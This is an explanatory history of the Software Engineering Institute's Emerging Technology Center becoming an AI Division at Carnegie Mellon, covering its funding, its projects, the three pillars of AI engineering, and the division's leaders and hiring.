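# From Emerging Technology Center to AI Division at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

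## The Software Engineering Institute and its Emerging Technology Center

In late June 2021 the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a defense research center that Carnegie Mellon University operates in Pittsburgh, announced a new division for artificial intelligence (AI). The division grew out of the institute's Emerging Technology Center (ETC), whose director, Matthew Gaston, became its head. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021) says the center had "initiated and nurtured" AI engineering, the institute's name for building, testing and maintaining AI systems by repeatable methods. In its early years, before it became an AI group, the center worked on almost any new technology that a government agency might want to use, including 3D printing.

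### A laboratory on contract

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC. According to its *About the SEI*, an FFRDC is a nonprofit public-private partnership that does research for the US government, and the Department of Defense (DoD) sponsors only ten of them. The government pays for the work under a long contract, and an outside organization, in this case Carnegie Mellon University, employs the people who do it.

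The DoD established the institute in 1984, and work began in early 1985 with 15 staff. Paul Nielsen, its longtime director, said at an anniversary event that Carnegie Mellon had to compete with other universities for the contract, and that many FFRDCs did not begin that way. Carnegie Mellon University's *Government, CMU and SEI Leaders Celebrate 40 Years of Advancing Software* puts the current staff at more than 600 and describes the SEI as the DoD's only FFRDC for software.

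The contract comes up for renewal every few years. The Software Engineering Institute's *2015 SEI Year in Review* gives the terms of July 2015 as five years, with an option for five more and a ceiling of $1.73 billion. Spread over ten years, that ceiling would allow about $173 million a year. An undated institute briefing gives annual revenue of $150 million, so the ceiling appears close to what the institute took in. The DoD renewed the contract again in June 2025.

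The SEI is small compared with its peers. *SEI Overview* (Software Engineering Institute, 2017) divides 5,750 staff-years of technical effort among the DoD's centers. MITRE, a corporation that runs several FFRDCs, accounts for 1,940 and Lincoln Laboratory for 1,104. Subtracting all the other centers from the total leaves 195 for the SEI, or about 3 percent. This count cannot include everyone who worked there, because *CMU SEI Collaboration* (Boleng, 2018) reports about 615 employees, some 70 percent of them (roughly 430 people) in technical work. The staff-years presumably cover only work that the DoD pays for.

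The DoD sponsors the institute, but other agencies also fund it. In fiscal 2015, the institute drew 51 percent of its funding from the DoD, 44 percent from other federal agencies and 5 percent from outside the federal government. The *2018 SEI Year in Review* gives the fiscal 2018 shares as 61 percent from the DoD, 35 percent from the Department of Homeland Security and other federal agencies, and 4 percent from non-federal sources. Neither year's review lists the ETC's funding separately. Neither gives the institute's total funding, so the ten-point rise in the DoD's share could mean that the DoD spent more or that the others spent less.

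### Two divisions and one center

Before 2021 the SEI had three technical units. The oldest was the CERT Division, which handles cybersecurity. It began in 1988 as a small team that responded to computer security incidents, and under its founding director, Richard Pethia, it grew into what the SEI describes as a research organization of more than 200 professionals. The Software Solutions Division covered software engineering, the institute's original subject. Edward Deets, a retired rear admiral, became its founding director in 2013, according to American Security Today's *Fmr Rear Adm Deets, CMU’s Cyber Division New Director (Learn More)*. The ETC became the third unit that same year.

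On paper the center ranked equally with the divisions. Gaston, who had joined the SEI in 2011, sat on the executive leadership team with Pethia and Deets. But in the 2015 organization chart, each division had a director, a deputy director and a chief scientist, while the center had only Gaston and a deputy, Eric Werner. The institute recalled that the ETC began as a "small but mighty" handful of staffers, but did not say how large it became.

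The Emerging Technology Center's mission was to help government organizations use technologies that had only just started to work. Gaston called these "recently possible" technologies, and his examples included 3D printing, autonomous machines, and the fast processing of very large amounts of data. Much of the center's job was to make existing technology from laboratories and companies practical for government customers.

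### The projects of 2015

The Software Engineering Institute's 2015 annual review gives the fullest account of what this meant in practice. Because the review was written for sponsors and several of its projects were proposals for the following two years, it is better evidence of the range of the center's work than of its results.

The most mature project was software for analyzing graphs. A graph here is a set of points and the links between them, such as computers and their connections to one another. Defense analysts use graph programs in intelligence work, network security and logistics. A fast graph program depends closely on the processor it runs on, so each new type of machine needs a new version, written by someone who understands both graphs and hardware. Machines that combine ordinary processors with graphics processors made the programming even harder. Werner and the project's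 leader, Scott McMillan, discussed this problem in a Software Engineering Institute podcast.

McMillan's team joined specialists from industry, universities and government to write a standard called GraphBLAS, short for Graph Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms. It turns questions about graphs into arithmetic on tables of numbers. Suppose that computer A can send messages to B and C, and that B and C can each send messages to D. Put a 1 in a table wherever the computer in that row can send to the computer in that column:

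| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The list (1, 0, 0, 0) stands for "start at A". Matrix multiplication of this list by the table gives (0, 1, 1, 0), so a message can reach B and C in one step. Multiplying the result by the table again gives (0, 0, 0, 2), because two routes lead to D in two steps. An analyst who only wants to know whether D is reachable can replace the addition with a logical "or" and get 1 instead of 2.

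A small set of such operations can express many graph analyses. A graph expert can therefore write an analysis as a series of standard operations while a hardware expert writes the fastest possible version of each operation for a given chip, and neither needs the other's expertise. By 2018 the group had released the specification and a set of tests that developers could run on their own versions. It was also working with Spiral, a Carnegie Mellon project that generates fast code, to automate the hardware expert's work.

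Dynamic network defense was at a much earlier stage. Attackers usually study a network before they strike, and changing the network continually makes what they learn outdated. Researchers had developed many techniques for this, mostly in isolation. In October 2015, a team under Andrew Mellinger set out to combine them in a reference platform, a model version that other developers could use to judge their own.

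The team planned to combine techniques from every layer of a system, including forced password changes and redundant copies of data that defenders can compare and restore. Another was "IP hopping", in which machines keep switching their network addresses. The team then had to find out which techniques help each other and which interfere with each other. Address hopping, for example, could confuse a monitoring tool that recognizes machines by their addresses. The combined platform would take some actions routinely and others in response to sensor readings. It would spread its services across the network so that losing one part would not bring down the rest, and it would keep a human defender informed and involved in decisions. At the time of the review, nearly all of this was still a design. The team had built a "walking skeleton", a programmers' term for a tiny version of a system that performs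 one small function from end to end.

The Cyber Intelligence Research Consortium focused more on training than on software. Members from government, the military and business met to improve at cyber intelligence, which means collecting and analyzing information about what attackers can do and intend to do. The consortium grew out of the Cyber Intelligence Tradecraft Project, a study of how 30 organizations did this work (Software Engineering Institute, 2015). In July 2015 it held its first crisis exercise, over two days in Pittsburgh. Participants included American Express and the bank PNC, and they had to trace the source of a fictional biological terror threat. People with an intelligence background worked out who the culprits were and how events fitted together, while people with a technical background analyzed a software tool the terrorists had made. Two liaisons carried findings between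 the groups. The ETC wrote the intelligence material, and the CERT Division provided the simulated networks and custom malware.

The remaining projects were new in 2015, and the institute described them in a few lines each:

- a way to extract biometric data from video, with possible uses in airport security, in assessing post-traumatic stress in returning soldiers and in catching people who hold up a photograph to fool a face scanner;
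- robots that explain their actions, so that soldiers would trust them with work like search and rescue or explosives detection;
- benchmarks for comparing machine learning platforms that can handle large amounts of data, for government and industry buyers who had no common yardstick;
- modular 3D printing, which borrowed from software engineering the habit of assembling a product from reusable parts, in order to make custom objects faster.

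Only the benchmarks were explicitly about machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data. The center's profile in the 2015 review does not contain the words "artificial intelligence."

### The turn toward AI

Three years later the emphasis had changed across the institute. Nielsen introduced the Software Engineering Institute's 2018 review as an account of software engineering "in the age of AI" and wrote that the portfolio in machine learning and AI had been growing quickly for several years. In February 2018 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the DoD, had recommended that the SEI and other defense laboratories set up research programs on the practical use of machine learning. The institute stressed that it had begun this work before anyone recommended it, and the ETC's 2015 benchmark project modestly supports this claim.

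Gaston described the institute's focus as "narrow AI", which he defined as single tasks that a machine can perform better than a human. The term more commonly means a system limited to one type of task, whether or not it outperforms people, and this broader meaning fits the SEI's projects better. The review's examples of such tasks are reading satellite images and using years of historical data to model future outcomes. In one project, the institute tried to predict when jet engines would need maintenance.

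By the institute's account, the biometric video idea had by then become a working program. Researchers at the ETC could measure a person's heart rate in real time with an ordinary web camera. Each heartbeat sends blood through the face and changes the color of the skin too slightly for anyone to notice. The program locates landmarks on the face, uses them to find the area where the pulse shows most clearly, and extracts the heart rate from the video of that area. Movement is the main difficulty, since a turn of the head changes the light on the skin far more than a pulse does. The researchers designed their algorithms for moving subjects, but the review includes no error rates, so it is hard to judge how well the program handled movement. Oren Wright and colleagues built on this work in a project to recognize emotion from fine variations in the voice.

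The center's work on satellite images has at least been judged in an outside contest. Ritwik Gupta, a machine learning researcher at the center, and two interns (an Air Force lieutenant and an undergraduate) entered the 2018 contest, which was run by a DoD innovation unit. The task was to find and classify objects in overhead images too large to analyze in one piece. The team cut each image into overlapping squares and varied the overlap according to how crowded the scene was. Overlap helps because an object that one square cuts in half may appear whole in the next. The entry finished in the top five.

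Some of the institute's AI work took place outside the center. The SEI's Tactical Technologies Group studied how machine learning could take over monitoring drone video. In the CERT Division, Nathan VanHoudnos and colleagues trained a neural network to detect buffer overflows, a common security flaw in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. The network performed nearly as well as the best existing tools on artificially generated code, but it took a long time to train. The ETC was therefore one of several contributors to the institute's AI work, which is relevant to any claim that the later division was simply the center renamed.

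The AI strategy team reflected this spread. Bobbie Stempfley, who had become director of the CERT Division, chaired it, and Gaston was a member. The institute did not explain the choice, but Stempfley's list of challenges suggests one reason a cybersecurity director might have seemed right for the job. She said military AI would operate in "contested space", where an adversary could attack the algorithm, the model, the data or the mission around them, and that the systems would also change over time in ways that someone had to understand and control. Gaston focused instead on engineering. He argued that moving narrow AI from the laboratory into military use would take "a mature discipline for AI engineering", and he thought an institute that had built such a discipline for software was well placed to do so for AI.

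## AI engineering and the case for a separate division

When Gaston called for a mature discipline of AI engineering in 2018, the SEI had not yet decided what the discipline would include. By 2021 it had a formal definition. In announcing the division, Carnegie Mellon University described AI engineering as a field of research and practice that combines systems engineering, software engineering, computer science and human-centered design to create AI systems that meet people's needs in their missions.

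Almost any careful work on AI could fit that definition. A diagram that Ipek Ozkaya, a technical director in the Software Solutions Division, showed in November 2021 makes the boundaries clearer. The diagram, from *What is Really Different in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems?* (Ozkaya, 2021), places AI engineering between "core AI" and the use of AI in missions. Core AI researchers develop new methods, engineers turn the methods into tools and practices, and users send back data, requirements and failures. For example, inventing a better way to recognize vehicles in photographs would be core AI. AI engineering would cover how to test the recognizer, how to update it when an adversary repaints its trucks, and how to tell an analyst when to distrust it.

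AI engineering is harder to distinguish from ordinary software engineering, because every AI system is also software. Roughly, software engineers have traditionally worked on programs whose rules a person wrote, while AI engineers work on systems in which at least one part learned its behavior from data. The technology industry has since come to use "AI engineering" more narrowly, for building products on large language models. The introduction to Huyen's *The AI Engineering Stack* describes many of the engineers who do this as regular software engineers who have learned the basics of these models.

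### The three pillars

The SEI divides AI engineering into three "pillars": scalable AI, robust and secure AI, and human-centered AI.

Scalable AI concerns meeting a mission's demands for size, speed and complexity. It includes managing data and models, choosing algorithms and computing infrastructure, and spreading AI through a large organization. Gaston (2021) illustrated it with two extremes in *The Beginnings of AI Engineering*, a talk at an MIT Lincoln Laboratory workshop that November. One was OpenAI's 2018 estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. The other was the Black Hornet Nano, a hand-sized military reconnaissance drone that can carry only a tiny processor and battery, so scaling AI for defense can mean shrinking a model as well as enlarging it.

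Robust and secure AI has to keep working under uncertainty or attack. Gaston sorted attacks by whether they make a system learn, do or reveal the wrong thing. A hypothetical program that finds aircraft in satellite images could be attacked in all three ways. An adversary who tampers with its training images could teach it to ignore any aircraft with a certain marking. An adversary who cannot reach the training data might instead paint a parked aircraft with a pattern that confuses the finished program. Someone able to send the program many queries might reconstruct sensitive details of its training images.

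Human-centered AI covers how people work with a system, how they oversee it, and whether it still suits the circumstances of its use. Gaston's defense example was a set of responsible AI guidelines for the Defense Innovation Unit, the DoD office that brings commercial technology into the military. Carol Smith and Alex Van Deusen of the SEI wrote the guidelines with three members of the unit, and they cover a project's planning, development and deployment. Some questions under this pillar are still basic. Carnegie Mellon University's *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI* (2022) includes the question of how a person and an AI system each learn that the context has shifted.

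### From a workshop to the white papers

Gaston credited the pillars to a 2019 workshop called AI Engineering for Defense and National Security. He did not name the participants or give their reasons on the slide, so it is unclear whether defense agencies agreed on the pillars or the institute wrote them as its own summary of a discussion.

That year the SEI also published *AI Engineering*, a short guide for decision makers by Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya. It recommends 11 practices, the first of which is to make sure that AI can and should solve the problem, since a simpler tool might do it better. Much of the rest is about upkeep. The guide warns that data and models may change far more often than the software around them, and that teams underestimate the resources they need "nine out of ten times", though it cites no study for this figure.

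In October 2020, the Software Engineering Institute (2020) announced that it would lead a national initiative in AI engineering for defense and national security, with funding and guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The institute promised a multiyear research roadmap, along with tools and practices, and invited other organizations to join. It did not disclose the budget. Work had evidently started earlier, because the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, had already mentioned the effort in its recommendations for the second quarter of 2020. The commission expected the initiative to help create a framework for testing AI.

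The initiative led to three white papers, one for each pillar, which the institute released at the end of June 2021, within days of announcing the new division. Rachel Dzombak, who led the institute's AI engineering work, said in ExecutiveGov's *Carnegie Mellon’s SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering* that the papers "state the open questions we see in the field" and identify gaps. They were a research agenda and contained few settled methods. More than a year later, a notice from SEI Webcasts (2022) still described the institute as only beginning to formalize the field. The SEI therefore created the division before AI engineering was an established discipline in the way that civil engineering is.

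### The argument for a new discipline

Nielsen gave the purpose of the division in the announcement. The DoD had sponsored the institute in 1984 to bring engineering discipline to software, and Nielsen wanted to do something similar for AI. AI systems were "one-time, custom-crafted solutions", and the division would help turn them into "repeatable, scalable and reliable programs and services". Together with the talks that Gaston and Dzombak gave that autumn, this amounts to an argument with four premises:

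1. Defense needs AI that it can rely on.
2. Machine learning behaves differently from programmed software. It learns from data, and its workings are opaque and hard to predict.
3. Existing engineering practice therefore leaves gaps.
4. An institute created to bring discipline to software is well suited to fill them.

Few people would dispute that the military needs reliable AI, but the institute's figures do little to show how far it was from having it in 2021. A notice for an April webcast (SEI Webcasts, 2021) cites unnamed "recent estimates" that about 85 percent of AI projects never get from concept to implementation. By September, SEI Webcasts had recast this as the question of why most AI deployments fail. These claims differ because a project that a manager cancels during planning has not failed in deployment.

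Gaston's talk offered firmer evidence, a set of 74 AI incidents that he credited to the nonprofit Partnership on AI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The incidents involve three types of failure. In a specification failure, the system's behavior doesn't match what its designer or operator intended, as when a program meant to catch engine faults learns to flag every engine. A robustness failure comes from a change in the surroundings or inputs, such as snow on terrain that was always bare in the model's training data. In an assurance failure, people can't adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. The 74 incidents show how AI systems fail, but they don't establish how often, because the slide doesn't give a count for each type or estimate how many AI systems were in use.

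The claim that machine learning is different has better support. In conventional software, Gaston said, a programmer gives explicit instructions, and an engineer can take the program apart and reason about the pieces. A machine learning model is too opaque for that. Gaston also contrasted "deterministic" software with "unpredictable" machine learning, which is a little imprecise. Many trained models are deterministic and give the same answer to the same input every time, but nobody can read the model and work out how it will treat an input unlike the ones in its tests.

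For support from outside the institute, Gaston quoted a warning that "we cannot rely exclusively on previous hardware and software engineering practices". The quotation is from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. The paper explains the warning more fully than the slide does. Testing a model on particular cases reveals only so much about how it will handle others. A short patch may rid a program of errors but will not do so for a model, and errors in a model are hard to trace because it has no separate modules. The paper also argues that because safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to the new problems of software, software methods will probably not carry over fully to machine learning.

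The same work lists four research problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue human values, which are hard to specify) and systemic safety, which appears on Gaston's slide as "external safety". Gaston compared them with the SEI's pillars. Robustness clearly matches one of the pillars, and monitoring and alignment overlap with the human-centered concern for oversight and intent. Scalable AI has no clear equivalent among the four problems or the three types of failure. Both lists are about safety, while scaling is largely about cost and usefulness, so the omission doesn't count against scalable AI. Still, the outside evidence supports only part of the institute's agenda.

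### Confidence and accuracy

Gaston dwelt on the gap in testing. He showed a common diagram of how a machine learning model gets from data into production, and asked where test and evaluation belonged in it. He answered in part that developers need to measure more than accuracy. If a pedestrian takes up 1 percent of a street photograph, a program that misses the pedestrian entirely can still label 99 percent of the image correctly.

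Calibration is a subtler case. Many classifiers give a confidence along with each answer, and a classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In symbols, for every level of confidence *p*,

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

In a hypothetical example, classifier A labels 100 images as "truck" or "tank", reports 90 percent confidence in each label, and gets 70 right. Someone who trusted that confidence would expect about 10 errors instead of 30, so A is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Classifier B also gets 70 right but reports 70 percent confidence in each label, so it is calibrated.

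| | Reported confidence | Correct out of 100 | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 70 | 70% | 20 points |
| Classifier B | 70% | 70 | 70% | 0 points |

A test that records only accuracy gives both classifiers the same score because it ignores their reported confidence. But suppose an analyst checks by hand every image on which the classifier is less than 80 percent confident. With classifier A, the analyst checks nothing and 30 wrong labels go through. With classifier B, the analyst checks all 100 images, which is slow but catches the errors if the analyst is careful. Calibration is not enough by itself either, since B is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, so its confidence scores don't help the analyst decide which images to check first.

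A classifier that is well calibrated in the laboratory can also be badly calibrated in the field. Hendrycks and colleagues consider calibration harder on data unlike the training data, and Gaston similarly distinguished the training set from "data in the wild". Eric Heim, an SEI researcher whose forthcoming work Gaston cited, and others at the institute then took up testing more generally. Turri, Dzombak and colleagues argued in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (2022) that tests of machine learning often use incomplete metrics, and that testers often work apart from the people who handle the rest of a system's life cycle.

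The way developers test software does have this gap, but the knowledge to fill it may already exist, since weather forecasters have checked the calibration of their forecasts for decades. An engineer could borrow their method without founding a new discipline.

### Extending the practice that already exists

The best argument for extending software engineering came from inside the SEI. In the same month as Gaston's talk, Ozkaya told an audience that "AI-enabled systems are software systems" and that AI worsens problems software engineers already had, such as vague specifications and hidden dependencies. The learned model is usually much smaller than the surrounding software that collects data, serves results and monitors performance, and a project can fail because of that software however good the model is.

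Ozkaya had evidence for this from a study with Grace Lewis and Stephany Bellomo. Data scientists usually train a model, software engineers build it into a system, and operations staff run it, and each group makes assumptions about what the others have done. The researchers interviewed practitioners about cases in which a wrong assumption had caused trouble, such as when a team tests a model on computers with different resources from the ones it will run on. They sorted the missing information into 7 categories covering 34 attributes, checked the results with a survey, and designed machine-readable descriptions that the groups could exchange. This is a very traditional software engineering remedy that needs no new theory of machine learning.

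Other organizations also applied existing engineering practices to AI. The Systems Engineering Research Center, a defense research center based at Stevens Institute of Technology, devoted part of its *AI4SE and SE4AI Workshop 2020* to applying systems engineering methods to systems that learn. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has urged AI engineers to adopt existing software security practices, such as protecting against untrusted code when a program opens an AI model file.

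Extension has limits, though, and Ozkaya's own talk describes some of them. Software teams often automate the release of new versions, and many now retrain models automatically in the same way. A data scientist retraining a model by hand would compare the old data with the new, find out where the model had been going wrong, and choose the training examples accordingly. The automated process skips those steps and refits the model to whatever data has come in. The Software Engineering Institute's *Comments on NIST AI RMF RFI* (2021), a response to the federal standards agency, raises a related difficulty. A system that goes on learning can form new links between concepts by itself, and the institute wrote that researchers still had to find out how people could assess such changes before accepting them. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the DoD, had argued more broadly in *Campaign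 for an AI Ready Force* that AI is not a finished program when it leaves development and has to go into real use to improve.

The SEI has a reply to the proposal to extend existing practice, though it concedes a good deal. Gaston called traditional software and systems engineering "critical" to reliable AI and claimed only that there were "important differences and gaps". The institute's definition of AI engineering includes software engineering. Ozkaya, for her part, expected the new discipline to drive progress. If Gaston and Ozkaya disagree at all, they disagree about how much of the trouble comes from the learned model and how much from everything around it, and neither talk has figures that would settle this.

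The question was still open in June 2023, when the SEI and a federal working group brought about 70 people together to discuss both fields. The report, NITRD's *U.S. Leadership in Software Engineering & AI Engineering* (2024), describes software engineering and AI engineering as "closely related disciplines" with blending boundaries. One of its five main themes is a call to redefine software engineering to include new technologies such as generative AI. Taken literally, that would make AI engineering part of software engineering.

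### From a discipline to a division

Defense's need for the discipline would not by itself make the SEI the right place for it. The main argument for the SEI is Nielsen's comparison with 1984. J. Michael McQuade, Carnegie Mellon's vice president for research, added the university's long record in AI, and *AI Engineering* (Dzombak, 2021) likewise cites the SEI's place within a world leader in AI as a reason for the work. These are fair qualifications. Experience with software should carry over well to managing data, versions and changes, but less well to the statistics of learned models, where the university's AI researchers would matter more. But neither the announcement nor the two talks compare the SEI with other candidates, such as the Systems Engineering Research Center or Lincoln Laboratory.

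The argument that a discipline needs its own division is weaker still, because the SEI was already doing this work, or could do it, without an AI division. The ODNI initiative had started under the Emerging Technology Center, the 2019 guide drew on the institute's expertise in software engineering, cybersecurity and applied AI, and Ozkaya's team of 26 in the Software Solutions Division counted AI-enabled systems as part of its work. The September webcast notice comes closest to explaining the decision. According to the notice, the SEI launched the division to ensure that its researchers were working on the hard questions of trustworthy AI, but many of them already were. Gaston's stated wish to "scale" the work is a better reason, because a division can give a growing field its own leadership and a clear place for sponsors to bring their problems, as software engineering and cybersecurity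 already had at the SEI.

Housing AI specialists and software engineers in separate divisions could also reproduce the separation that the SEI warns its customers about, unless the two groups work on projects together. In the institute's own research, Ozkaya and her colleagues traced failures to data scientists and software engineers who worked apart and did not share what they knew. Horneman and colleagues had advised putting data scientists inside software engineering teams. The SEI may have considered this risk, but it did not address it in the announcement or the talks.

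The SEI also stood to gain from its own argument. By Ozkaya's figures, roughly 14 percent of its annual funding ($21 million of $145 million) was research money that the DoD provided directly, and much of the rest presumably depended on agencies choosing to pay for particular projects. Gaston ended his talk by asking the audience to advocate for AI engineering, help build it as a discipline and support the SEI's research agenda. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and independent researchers agreed with the SEI about the nature of machine learning. But support for the claims that the SEI was the right place for the work, and that the work needed a division, came from the SEI and Carnegie Mellon themselves.

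## The creation of the division, its leaders and its staff

The SEI announced the AI Division on Monday, June 28, 2021. The date comes from a trade press article, *Matthew Gaston to Head AI Division at Carnegie Mellon’s Software Engineering Institute* (Leishman, 2021), which covered the appointment on Tuesday, June 29, and attributed the news to a statement the institute made on Monday. Carnegie Mellon published its own version on July 1.

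According to the announcement, the division's researchers would work on applied AI and on the engineering problems of designing and deploying AI systems. As director, Gaston planned to start new projects, work with Carnegie Mellon's AI researchers and find collaborators in government, industry and academia. Nielsen spoke of "forming and growing" the division, so he evidently expected it to expand.

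Carnegie Mellon University gave no budget, headcount or opening date for the division, and it named nobody in it except Gaston. Press releases often omit such details. The university also did not explain what would happen to the Emerging Technology Center, which is odder because the division was to "draw on" the center's work and take its director.

### What became of the center

The SEI could have renamed the center, merged it with AI teams from the other divisions, or opened the division alongside it. The announcement calls Gaston "currently director" of the center, which, read literally, suggests that the center and the division would both exist, at least for a while.

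The center's name soon began to disappear from the institute's material. In a notice for a webcast that September, SEI Webcasts introduced Gaston as director of the AI Division and "Founding Director" of the center. A founding director can still be in office, so the second title does not show whether he still led the center. On the slides for his November talk, Gaston listed only one SEI post, director of the AI Division. By July 2023, according to a Software Engineering Institute briefing, the institute had three divisions, for software, AI and cybersecurity. "Emerging Technology" was by then one of the AI Division's focus areas.

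In 2015 the SEI had two divisions and a center, and in 2023 it had three divisions. If the center had continued separately, there should have been four units in 2023. The AI Division therefore probably replaced the center between July 2021 and July 2023, and Gaston's job titles suggest that this happened early in that period. But none of these documents records a decision to close the center or gives a date for it.

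The division's later language also shows signs of continuity with the center. Gaston used to describe the center's subject as the "recently possible," and a Software Engineering Institute job advertisement for the division's Mission Innovation Lab uses the same phrase, though the lab applies it only to AI.

The SEI kept some of its AI work outside the new division. *Introduction to Software Solutions Division* (Robert, 2022) listed several AI projects that the software division still had 18 months after the announcement. A group under Ozkaya studied how to run machine learning on small computers in the field, where a more accurate model may be too slow or use too much memory. It also studied which data these computers should keep and what they should show users.

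Another team in the software division, under Dionisio de Niz, worked on what Robert called a "safety envelope" for machine learning, which lets a learned program act freely within limits that a separate mechanism enforces. If a learned program steering a drone commanded a turn into a no-fly zone, for example, the mechanism would override the command in time to keep the drone out. Engineers have to verify the mechanism and protect it from faults and attacks, but they don't have to predict everything the learned program might do. This work is very close to the AI Division's own subject of robust and secure AI.

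The CERT Division also kept some AI work. The 2023 briefing lists AI for cybersecurity, media manipulation, and the verification and validation of AI among CERT's subjects, and testing and evaluating AI systems among the AI Division's. Verification and validation overlaps with testing and evaluation, at least by name, and the briefing does not explain how the divisions shared the work.

Most likely, the SEI turned the center into a division and narrowed its subject to AI, while the AI teams in the other two divisions mostly stayed where they were. It is unclear whether everyone at the center moved to the new division. In 2021 the center also researched advanced computing and human-machine interaction, and some of that work had little to do with AI.

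### Gaston and the division's other leaders

Gaston had spent much of his career in intelligence and defense. According to the Software Engineering Institute's profile *Matt Gaston, Ph.D*, he served in the US Air Force and spent ten years at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects the government's own. He was technical director of the NSA's Advanced Analysis Laboratory. He studied mathematics at the University of Notre Dame and earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, specializing in AI and machine learning.

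He went from the NSA to General Dynamics C4 Systems, part of a large defense contractor, where he was research director of the Viz business area and led research for the Battle Management System Division. While there, he also sat on an advisory board for a Sandia National Laboratories project on analyzing very large networks, which could be used in cybersecurity and in stopping the spread of weapons. He joined the SEI in 2011. The center's graph software dealt with much the same kind of problem as the Sandia project, so his earlier interests may have shaped its program, although his biographies don't make that connection.

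Nielsen cited Gaston's experience in industry, the DoD and the intelligence community as a reason to expect that the division's AI would meet its users' needs. Gaston had worked inside the kind of agency that would pay for the division's projects, and he had also published research on machine learning and multi-agent systems.

Rachel Dzombak led "digital transformation" in the division's first months, the SEI's term for preparing its customers to adopt, use and maintain AI. She came from the University of California, Berkeley, where she had been an innovation fellow and a member of the teaching faculty and had researched design, innovation and systems thinking. Her doctorate was in civil and environmental engineering. Her background suited a job that was mainly about how organizations take up a technology, though it was unusual for a leader in an AI group. She was still using the title of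 digital transformation lead in October 2021, but it is unclear how long she kept the post.

By mid-2024 the university was advertising for a second-in-command. Carnegie Mellon University's *Deputy Director, Artificial Intelligence Division* describes a manager more than a researcher. The deputy would run the division's business and operations, recruit staff, advise Gaston on strategy and meet customers. Candidates needed to know how the DoD pays for research and how to get things done in a bureaucracy. The university strongly preferred an advanced degree, but would accept a business degree from someone who had led technical organizations.

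The deputy could work in Pittsburgh or in Arlington, Virginia, near the Pentagon. A deputy based in Arlington would have to spend at least one week a month in Pittsburgh, and the job could involve travel up to 40 percent of the time. The post may not have been new, since the center had a deputy director in 2015. It is also unclear who got the job.

Gaston apparently still led the AI Division in 2026. *Dr. Matt Gaston*, a profile from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a trade association, was online in August 2026 and lists him as the division's current director. The profile is undated, so it is weaker evidence than a recent announcement.

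### The institute above the division

The division depends on the contract under which Carnegie Mellon runs the SEI. The option in the 2015 contract ran out in mid-2025, and that June the Air Force, which handles the contract for the DoD, awarded the university a new one. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) gives its value as $1.5 billion over five years, to June 2030. The award was "sole-source," meaning the university had no competitors, unlike in 1984.

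The new contract is worth up to $300 million a year, roughly 73 percent more than the 2015 ceiling of about $173 million a year. US consumer prices rose by about 35 percent over the decade, so the real increase is closer to 28 percent. Both dollar figures are best read as limits on government spending, and actual spending could be well below them.

None of this shows how much the AI Division receives. Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*, which announced the renewal, lists ten achievements from the institute's 40 years without naming the division. Three of them concern AI: helping to establish AI engineering, leading the national initiative, and starting a team that responds to security incidents in AI systems.

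In February 2026 the university announced that Nielsen would step down after more than two decades. Before joining the SEI, he spent 32 years in the Air Force and commanded its research laboratory, which had about 10,000 people and a yearly budget of about $3.5 billion. Carnegie Mellon University's *Paul Nielsen to Conclude Over Two Decades of Guiding the SEI's Growth* credits him with more than tripling the institute's annual funding and puts the total over his tenure at nearly $3 billion. That averages less than $150 million a year, about half of what the new contract allows.

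Nielsen agreed to stay until the university had found a successor, which took about nine months. On November 2, 2026, the university named Jason M. Brown director and chief executive (Software Engineering Institute, *Carnegie Mellon University Names Jason Brown Next Director and CEO*, 2026). Nielsen had run the institute since well before the division existed, so this is the first change of SEI director in the division's history. It comes early in the contract, more than three years before the next renewal. Brown could in principle rearrange the divisions, as Nielsen did in 2021.

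### Labs and staff

The announcement, the later briefings and the leaders' biographies do not give the number of people who work in the division. The whole institute has more than 600 staff, but there is no good reason to assume its three divisions are equal in size. The SEI's job advertisements do show what kind of people it wants to hire and where in the division they would work.

The most detailed advertisements are for AI engineers in the Mission Innovation Lab, which adapts new AI methods for military and intelligence use. The advertisements mention the Department of War, a name the DoD began using in September 2025, so they probably date from then or later. Much of the work involves large language models. Engineers would build agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps, often with the help of other software. They would also build systems for retrieval-augmented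 generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages before it answers. This is meant to make the answers more accurate.

The lab also wants people who can adapt a large model cheaply. One method it names is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model contains large tables of numbers, called weights, and ordinary retraining may change all of them. LoRA leaves a table *W* as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*:

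*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, an engineer has to train only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many. That takes far less memory, and the engineer can keep a separate pair of small tables for each task.

These skills fit the technology industry's narrower sense of "AI engineering." But the lab also asks for experience with computer vision and forecasting, and the engineers would test models against deliberate attacks, scan software for security flaws and monitor systems in use. Those duties are closer to the SEI's broader definition.

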